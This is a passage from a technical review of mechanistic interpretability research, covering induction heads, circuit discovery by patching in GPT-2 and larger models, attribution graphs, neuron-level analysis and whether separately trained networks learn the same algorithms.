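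Luger and colleagues used the same kind of analysis on a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and predicts another line break. The strongest pair of features behind its attention matched the sound at the end of the current line with a line break that followed a similar sound. The OV circuit copied the line break, so the inexact matching was all in the QK circuit. The researchers also found heads that match words across languages, opposites, relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle", and items in the same position in different lists.

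Matching can also depend on the wider context. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) used a text that links San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then mentions the Alamo again and ends with "San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in a late layer attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in an early layer attended about equally to both.

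To study this with random tokens, the researchers built sequences from short blocks such as b c a and c b a. The token after c is a in one block and b in the other, so a model has to identify the block to predict the next token. Induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right continuation as the sequence went on, but those in earlier layers did not. When they removed all the induction heads, accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and dropped sharply in one with 3 billion. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

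They also removed a previous-token head just before one of the context-sensitive induction heads. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it barely favored those from the correct block. The previous-token head had apparently passed on information about the wider context as well as the identity of the previous token. This extends the mechanism found in the small models.

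### Heads that pass on something else

In other cases, the head's output is not a copy of what it attends to. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave Gemma-2 9B sums whose answers were one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3=. The model usually continued with 7. They traced this to six heads that attend from the last equals sign to the earlier answers. These heads use the output of earlier heads, which attend from each answer to the equals sign before it, where the model had predicted the ordinary sum.

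When the researchers replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a prompt with correct sums, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86 percent to zero and the model went back to ordinary addition. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. Each of the first six heads supplies part of the "add one" rule. One promotes the ordinary sum plus one, for example, and others make different adjustments.

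Ye and colleagues call this "function induction" because the layout resembles that of an induction circuit. But the connection they traced runs from the earlier heads into the later heads' values (V-composition), whereas an ordinary induction head depends on K-composition.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B on patterns such as "sun pen sun, dog key dog, box leaf", where the answer is "box". No word repeats between examples, so matching words cannot give the answer. They describe three stages:

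1. **Early heads label each word by its role.** In "sun pen sun", both occurrences of "sun" get the same role, A, and "pen" gets the role B.
2. **Symbolic induction heads predict the next role.** They attend to the last word of each complete example and pass on its role, here A.
3. **Retrieval heads find the word.** They attend to the word with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

The researchers tested whether the symbolic heads represent a word's role rather than the word itself by patching activity between prompts in which the same word had different roles. They report that these heads are distinct from standard induction heads. Feucht and colleagues consider them the same as function-vector heads, so the number of distinct mechanisms depends partly on how researchers label them.

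*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "semantic induction heads" for heads in InternLM2-1.8B that attend to one word and promote another related to it, such as a verb's object. Unlike ordinary induction heads, these heads do not need to find an earlier example of a pattern and continue it.

### One mechanism or several

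The rhyme, "Aunt Sally" and "San Antonio" examples support the view that a single mechanism is working on richer inputs. Earlier layers supply more informative queries and keys, and the head then copies as usual. Even the two-layer constructions can use partial matches.

Concept induction is harder to fit into this account because it mostly uses different heads. These heads attend to a different position and pass on different information, and removing them harms different tasks. Function induction and symbolic induction fit even less well, because their heads pass on a rule or a role. Overall, the evidence suggests that there are several mechanisms, which all search the context for a relevant position and then use what is there.

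The boundaries between these groups of heads are less certain. Each team ranked heads by its own score, and separate rankings can produce separate groups even if most heads do several things. Some heads both copy tokens and attend to the ends of words, which suggests some mixing. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, found some separation in a pattern-completion task. Removing 130 heads that attend to repeated items lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the outputs of other heads.

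Studying small models gave researchers the right basic account of how a head continues a pattern, which is that it searches the context and then copies. It also gave them the distinction between QK and OV circuits, which they could use to locate the looseness in the rhyme head. But the simple induction circuit in small models copies one token at a time and cannot copy a word as a unit. It also has only one route for copying, whereas a large model can lose its main token-copying heads and still reproduce meaningful text.

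In their ablation experiments on few-shot tasks, Yin and Steinhardt used a random-token test that mainly finds token-copying heads. Their exclusion rule would also have kept the strongest concept-copying head in Llama 2 from being ablated. Their finding that induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy therefore applies to token induction, and does not show how much this second route, concept induction, contributes.

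## Tracing whole circuits in larger models

Scores and ablations can show that a head matters, but not how it works with the rest of the model to produce an answer. Researchers can read this from the weights of a two-layer attention-only model, but in larger models they have to find the circuit by experiment, usually for one narrow behaviour at a time.

### Finding a circuit by patching

The usual procedure has four steps:

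1. **Choose a behaviour with a clear right answer.** If the answer is a single token, researchers can measure success by comparing its logit with that of a plausible wrong answer.
2. **Write paired inputs.** The two inputs should be as similar as possible apart from the information that determines the answer.
3. **Patch components from one input into the other.** Researchers keep the components that change the answer most, then look for earlier components that feed them.
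4. **Test the circuit by itself.** They ablate the components left out of the circuit and check whether the model still gives the right answer.

Ordinary activation patching measures a head's total effect, including its effect through later heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which isolates one route by changing only what a head sends to a chosen target. The target can be the logits, or the queries, keys or values of a later head. Researchers can therefore work backwards from the output one connection at a time.

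Programs can automate much of this search. But according to *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), earlier programs relied on activation patching or approximations to it, and were often slow or inaccurate.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule for finding it is to list the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

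The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates. In the paired inputs, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name appeared twice. They measured the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 on the original sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

The model preferred the right name in 99.3 percent of sentences, but gave it an average probability of only 49 percent. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not its whole prediction. Success rates depend on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, reports 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model on this task.

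The circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds:

| Heads | Active at | Attend to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | signal that "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | end of the text | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
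| Name mover | end of the text | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | end of the text | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | end of the text | varies | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the three name movers first, because these heads had the largest direct effect on the answer. To check that the heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. They then found four S-inhibition heads that feed the name movers' queries. Patching these connections made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

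In this circuit, the output of the induction heads goes into the values of the S-inhibition heads, which use it as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. This is unexpected because an induction head at the second "John" should normally attend to "went" and make it more likely as the next word. These heads do attend to "went", and they pass the usual test on repeated random tokens.

To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from other sentences. When the earlier name was in a different position in the other sentence, the drop in logit difference was at least 88 percent as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the names differed but the positions were the same, it was less than 8 percent as large. The effect therefore depended mostly on the position of the earlier name rather than on which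 name it was.

Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce this pointer, or check the mechanism in the weights. Researchers who later broke attention outputs into smaller features concluded that the model tracks whether a name comes before or after "and", rather than its position as such. The original account identified the right heads but described the information passing between them less accurately.

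A high prefix-matching score can correctly identify an induction head in a large model without showing what the head contributes to a particular task. Removing one such head would make GPT-2 worse at choosing "Mary", even though the head does not copy "Mary" from anywhere.

### How complete the circuit is

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the average logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. They describe this as 87 percent of the model's performance and call this property faithfulness.

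In the test, the circuit had substantial help from the rest of the model. Researchers left all the MLPs in place, and the model cannot do the task without any MLPs after the first layer. They also replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences with the same template, which preserved information about the grammar.

A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while lacking parts of the mechanism. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head version. But removing all three name movers from the full model reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 developed backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

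To look for missing parts, they removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compared the results:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

F is the average logit difference. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit with only one route will look faithful. If we remove that route from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails but the model still succeeds, which shows that the circuit is missing the other route.

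The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers chose K at random or removed all heads of one kind. But when they searched for the worst set, one head at a time, they found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. On this test the circuit did about as badly as the smaller one. The sets usually mixed several kinds of head and had no obvious interpretation, so the researchers could not tell what the circuit was missing.

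The explanation did help the researchers find inputs that confuse the model. Since the circuit works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should interfere with it. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses made the model prefer "John" in 23.4 percent of sentences, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but it was still a successful prediction on new text.

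Researchers have not agreed on one way to judge such explanations. Barez and colleagues propose a standard evaluation with five dimensions.

### Multiple-choice answers in a model with 70 billion parameters

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small. The paper studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D.

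The researchers chose this task partly because smaller models in the same family cannot do it. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 26 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. It got 32 percent when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead, so it had some of the knowledge but could not connect an answer to its letter. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68 percent on letters and 65 percent on text.

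Studying the smaller models would not have revealed this circuit. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability appears only in the large model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the step is inherently difficult. A small model trained on many such questions might therefore learn it.

Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, which is too many to patch one at a time without a great deal of computation. The researchers first used logit attribution, which calculates each component's direct contribution from a single run:

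contribution to the logits = W_U × (component's output) / RMS

The model rescales the final residual stream by its root mean square (RMS). With the RMS held fixed, the logits are the sum of the components' contributions. Measured by these contributions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80 percent of the positive direct effect on the correct letter. Patching in the outputs of all 45 components from another question recovered almost all of the model's performance on that other question.

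When the researchers patched components individually, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers could not explain why. A head in layer 24 had a large total effect because it moved information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where later heads used it in their queries.

Some of those later heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads, attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Like induction heads, they search the context for something to copy, but they have to match a letter to the chosen answer rather than look for what followed an earlier token.

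To find out what the heads match, the researchers compressed their queries, keys and values to three dimensions each. This did not reduce performance on ordinary questions. The compressed queries and keys seemed to represent whether a token was an answer label and, if so, its place in the list. A head could then find the right letter by matching, say, the third label.

This explanation accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour when random letters replaced A, B, C and D. A complete explanation would still have worked, because the third label is still third. The methods for locating components worked in a much larger model, but the explanation of what those components compute only partly extended beyond the original questions. The study also traced mainly the last steps of the circuit and did not try to explain how the model identifies the right answer.

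### Attribution graphs

A head or an MLP can do many unrelated things on different inputs, so a circuit made of whole components may be too coarse. Researchers have tried to build circuits from features instead. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) did this for induction and indirect objects in GPT-2 small. Anthropic then extended the approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

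Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, began by building a replacement model, in which a second network called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)
ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec,(k→ℓ) a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists how active each feature is, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets activity below a threshold to zero. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the real MLP outputs with as few active features as possible. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about a hundred were typically active at each token.

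With the best transcoder, the replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original in about half the cases tested. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so it left out many easy ones.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model by adding back everything it missed. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values in the original model. These corrections force the outputs to match exactly, so the match does not show that the two models work the same way.

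With these values fixed, each feature affects later ones by a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows from the prompt, through the active features, to the predicted token. Corrections appear as "error nodes", which have arrows leading out but none leading in. Since a full graph can have millions of arrows, the researchers usually remove about 90 percent of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour. Even then, hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, which people have to group and label.

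The graphs revealed several mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it adds two numbers, some features estimate the size of the answer while others compute its last digit. For example, one group responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Anthropic also reports that the model sometimes uses concepts shared between languages. In another circuit, features for familiar people or things suppress features that promote "I can't answer" responses.

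The researchers checked such explanations by strengthening or weakening groups of features and seeing whether the output changed as expected, which it usually did in the published examples. The graphs predicted effects a few layers later reasonably well, but they were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

In the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, so they show what the method can find but not how much of the model's behaviour it explains. In one failure, a disguised request for malware produced so many error nodes that the team could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

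### Why the graphs missed induction

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they omit the most important part of an induction circuit. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Its attribution graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but does not show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

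The graphs include the OV circuits but not the QK circuits. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their method would have the same problem with a two-layer attention-only model, which the older weight analysis fully explains. They found many other prompts, including multiple-choice questions, for which this omission made the graphs essentially useless.

Kamath and colleagues added the missing part four months later. As the previous section described, they break an attention score into pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. To use these pairs in a graph, they also had to know which heads carried each effect. This is hard with a transcoder because two features may be many layers apart, and the number of routes through the heads between them grows exponentially with that distance.

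They therefore replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream into features at every layer. An arrow now crosses only one layer, so it cannot pass through a chain of heads. For a feature s at an earlier token and a feature t at a later one, the contribution of head h is

A^h × a_s a_t × (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s)

A^h is the head's attention from the later token to the earlier one, a_s and a_t are the features' activities, and v_s and v_t are their directions. This change makes effects through the MLPs nonlinear, so those parts of the graph may apply only to the prompt being studied.

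In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers traced both steps of induction. At the first "Sally", one group of heads attends back to "Aunt" and records that the name belongs to an aunt. At the second "Aunt", another group uses that record to find "Sally" and copies it. This connection between heads is K-composition, which Elhage and colleagues also found in small models.

The match is not exact. In the small models, the previous-token head finds its target by position. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the corresponding heads matched features for first names with features for titles that come before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." The researchers left out position information, so its role is unclear, but it probably matters when a text mentions several aunts.

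The researchers had to change the keys of between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". When some heads stopped attending to "Sally", others in later layers began to do so. When the researchers kept the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Backup behaviour like that of GPT-2's name movers therefore also occurs in a production model.

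The method also helped explain how the model answers multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku used heads that attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature from the right option to a wrong one could change the model's choice. But error nodes hid most of how the model had identified the right answer.

Some techniques from small models proved useful again, including the analysis of eigenvalues that had helped to identify matching in two-layer models. When asked whether bananas are yellow, the model used one group of heads that attends when a property fits and another that attends when it doesn't. The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive in the first group and mostly negative in the second.

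Even so, the method explains attention scores rather than attention itself. A head's attention to one token also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and researchers still have to look for important competing tokens by hand.

### Where the approach stands in late 2026

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders became popular because individual MLP neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons spreads its concepts across overlapping groups of them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this was largely a mistake and that researchers can study neurons directly.

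Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats each neuron as two halves, one for positive activity and one for negative. In a preliminary study of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these halves had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. The figures depend on how much weak activity researchers include and what they count as one job. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself" during training. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count these as separate jobs.

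*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports part of the argument. It looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel, and promotes "John" in both cases. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required altering many neurons, but most of them represented something related to that fact.

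If these results hold up, researchers could trace many circuits through a model's own neurons and would not have to wonder whether a replacement model works the same way. But even if each neuron is readable, the explanation of a circuit may still be long. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, meaning that a model needs few of them at a time. The pseudonymous writer inneratom-ai tested this on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), allowing the loss to rise by 2.9 percent. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5 percent of its neurons for each token, compared with 37.9 percent for the smallest, but that was still about twenty times as many neurons.

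The findings also concern MLPs, while induction depends on which tokens attention heads attend to. They come from models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a writer using the name testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the findings apply to those labs' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

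Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more direct work on safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

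Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may become a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic also needs to investigate past misbehaviour, and a partial account of what a model was representing when it acted can be useful for this even if nobody can trace the whole circuit.

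## Comparing the circuits of different models

Researchers traced most of the circuits described above in one model at a time. To use a small model's circuit as a guide to a large model, we have to assume that separately trained models solve the same problem in the same way. The 2022 argument by extrapolation relies on this assumption, which several studies have since tested.

Two models have the same behaviour if they give the same answers. They use the same algorithm if they also go through the same intermediate steps, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a word and copying what followed. They use the same components if corresponding heads carry out those steps. Head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so components are easiest to compare across snapshots of one model. Removing induction heads affects some models more than others, which suggests that models that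 share an algorithm may still rely on it to different degrees.

### One circuit across sizes and stages of training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. They used four simple tasks, including the "Mary and John" task from the previous section and one that involves completing a range of years with a later year. At each point, they kept the smallest circuit that retained at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

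In the 160-million-parameter model, heads changed roles while performance stayed stable. One head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head promoted the next item in a sequence, which helps with tasks involving years. It lost this function near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer began performing it.

To check whether the algorithm changed too, the researchers worked out the "Mary and John" circuit at the end of training and then measured its links in other snapshots and larger models:

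strength of a link = (effect of ablating the circuit's heads) / (effect of ablating everything that could feed the same target)

Link strengths were measured from the induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, and from the last heads in the circuit to the answer. The strengths were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the link to the answer. They stayed steady once the circuit had formed, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

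This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the components that carry it out change. But a strength of 50 percent means that other components account for half the effect, and some details differ between models. The larger models' circuits have duplicate-token heads, but the 160-million-parameter model's circuit does not. Heads that suppress repeated names work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, where they mainly suppress the wrong name. The evidence also comes from a single family of models trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

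### Shared computations behind different weights

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) compares models from several families by looking for directions in their internal activity instead of individual heads. A "core" is a small set of directions that a model needs for a task. To find it, Schiffman selected directions along which the activity varies a lot and which strongly affect the output. The model should still do the task with only the core and fail without it.

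In the simplest test, three one-layer transformers, each starting from different random weights, learned to predict the same four-state Markov chain. Their trained weights were almost unrelated. Each model represented a position with 64 numbers, but a three-dimensional core was enough for the task. The three cores lay at nearly right angles to one another, yet after a linear change of coordinates they matched with a mean correlation of about 0.99. The models had therefore learned the same computation but stored it in different directions.

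Schiffman then studied six language models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction in the later layers controlled whether verbs were singular or plural. The test measured how often a model favoured plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored at least 0.91 with only this direction and at most 0.25 without it. When Schiffman reversed the direction during text generation, GPT-2 Medium wrote "all men is created equal".

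A shared direction close to the output may only show that each model represents its answer before writing it. The "Mary and John" task is more informative because it takes several steps. Schiffman found one core at the repeated name and another at the end of the sentence, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. A linear map fitted to each model predicted, on average, 77 percent of the change in the core at the end when the core at the name was swapped. A map fitted to a different model predicted 60 percent after the two models' activations were aligned, and none when the alignment was shuffled.

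So the relation between two intermediate steps carries over between model families. This result does not identify the heads involved, or show whether they detect the repeated name by induction or in some other way. Schiffman acknowledges that finding a necessary, sufficient and controllable core still leaves much of a mechanism undescribed.

### Different-looking circuits with the same function

Two models may use the same algorithm even if an automated search finds different circuits in them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that even repeated searches of one model give different circuits for the same copying task. Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target, ten more random tokens and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target.

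They searched five Pythia models, running three searches per model on each of five token samples: one from each of four frequency bands and one mixed. This produced 15 circuits per model, or 75 in all. The table shows the connections that two circuits had in common, as a share of all the connections in either. It also shows how accurate circuits found with rarer tokens were on more common ones, and the reverse.

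| Model | In common, same band | In common, different bands | Rarer to more common | More common to rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 79.5% | 76.3% | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| 160 million | 58.9% | 55.7% | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| 410 million | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 1 billion | 47.8% | 46.5% | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5% | 36.6% | 92.1% | 71.7% |

In the largest model, two searches using tokens of similar frequency found circuits that shared only 38.5 percent of their connections, barely more than when the frequencies differed. To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers added the connections found in only one frequency band's circuit to those that all the circuits shared. The additions improved performance on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own band. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least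 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The part that links previous-token heads to induction heads was almost entirely common to all bands.

The method can also detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after a different cue. Direct ablations showed that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the search found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

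Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits within each model, so they did not test whether different models use the same algorithm. Their results do show that low overlap between circuits is weak evidence of different algorithms. But it is also unsafe to assume that circuits with low overlap do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in circuit analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits do the same thing, for example by running each on the other's inputs.

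### GPT-2's second induction mechanism

The ordinary induction circuit uses K-composition with a previous-token head. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of the alternative that uses Q-composition. One head attends from the current token to its earlier copy and brings back that copy's position, s. A second head then looks one place further on:

target position = s + 1

In the sequence A B C A, the first head finds the earlier A at position 1, and the second attends to position 2 and copies B.

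Both methods work on repeated random tokens, so the prefix-matching score cannot distinguish them. Ablating previous-token heads should help tell them apart, because only the ordinary circuit needs those heads. Wang and colleagues found previous-token heads feeding induction heads in GPT-2 small, so that model has the ordinary circuit too. It's unclear how much of its copying depends on the other method.

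At a more general level, both methods implement the same algorithm, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The methods may differ because GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, where heads can copy it. Pythia, Llama and many newer models apply this information only when they compute attention scores, as Elhage and colleagues' small models did. In this respect, the small models may be a better guide to newer large models than to GPT-2, although a model can also learn to compute positions itself.

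### The clock and the pizza

The best-known case of similar networks learning different algorithms comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (10 + 3 = 1). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others had to attend equally to every position.

The main networks they analysed placed the numbers on circles, so that number a had the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w sets the spacing. A "clock" network adds the angles of the two numbers. A "pizza" network averages their coordinates, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out the answer from the slice that contains the point. The two methods give a possible answer c different scores:

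clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock face, the average of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling 3 gives 6. The average of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, and doubling 9 gives 18, which is also 6 on the clock. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is at the centre and has no direction. This makes the extra factor in the pizza formula zero, so every answer gets the same score. Pizza networks reduce this problem by combining several circles with different spacings.

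In a network with uniform attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula about 75 percent. As the researchers increased the role of attention, networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp threshold. The threshold was higher for wider networks. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers in the main experiments arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left the other arrangements largely unexplained.

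Two later papers from one group of researchers argue that the clock and pizza networks are more alike than they seem. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), both use the same general strategy. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers that lie close together on one circle, and combining several circles singles out the right number. The paper compares the two networks to two programs that run the same search with different data structures.

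Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that even the implementations are nearly the same. They examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the clock and the pizza network, the inputs to a group of MLP neurons formed the disc expected from averaging two points on a circle, and two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variation. They found the same similarity across hundreds of networks they trained themselves.

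Another design, which received the two numbers' vectors side by side, produced a doughnut shape instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count it as the same family, because flattening the doughnut in a certain way gives the disc. Claims of universality therefore depend on the level of description. A broad description can be true of every network but fail to predict a particular network's mistakes, such as trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

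### What, where and how in two code models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two language models for code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports. For each concept, Wilam used prompts that contained it in varied settings and recorded which MLP neurons were active on all of them. Other prompts contained the concept's keyword only in a comment, string or variable name. The main measure was the share of a concept's neurons that responded to the concept but not to the keyword alone.

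Largely the same concepts had the most dedicated neurons in Qwen and DeepSeek, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But these neurons were in different layers, with concept-specific activity peaking around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and in layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. Activity also built up differently from layer to layer. For six simple Python concepts, such as "break" and "import", Qwen had an early burst in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had little activity until layers 10 to 12.

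Researchers therefore cannot assume that a method tuned to one layer of one model will work at the same layer of another. But two models can perform the same computation at different layers. Induction heads, for example, sit relatively earlier in large models than in small ones. Wilam's measure also covers MLP neurons but not attention, and it shows which concepts have their own neurons but not what algorithm uses them. The study applied the same activity threshold to both models, so part of the contrast may come from differences in their typical activation size.

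### Several explanations for one network

Comparing algorithms is harder if several explanations fit each network equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests of a circuit leave only one explanation.

They trained a tiny MLP, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR). The output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build this from simpler operations, including:

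(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answer on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations, for a total of more than 45,000. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms instead of circuits, and intervened on neurons to find ones that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to the neurons.

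Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, but no network in the study had just one circuit interpretation.

These networks are much simpler than language models, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so the tests can rule out relatively few explanations. An induction circuit has to work for tens of thousands of tokens. But the varied copying circuits in Pythia suggest that size alone may not solve the problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer, but less so when it was confident.

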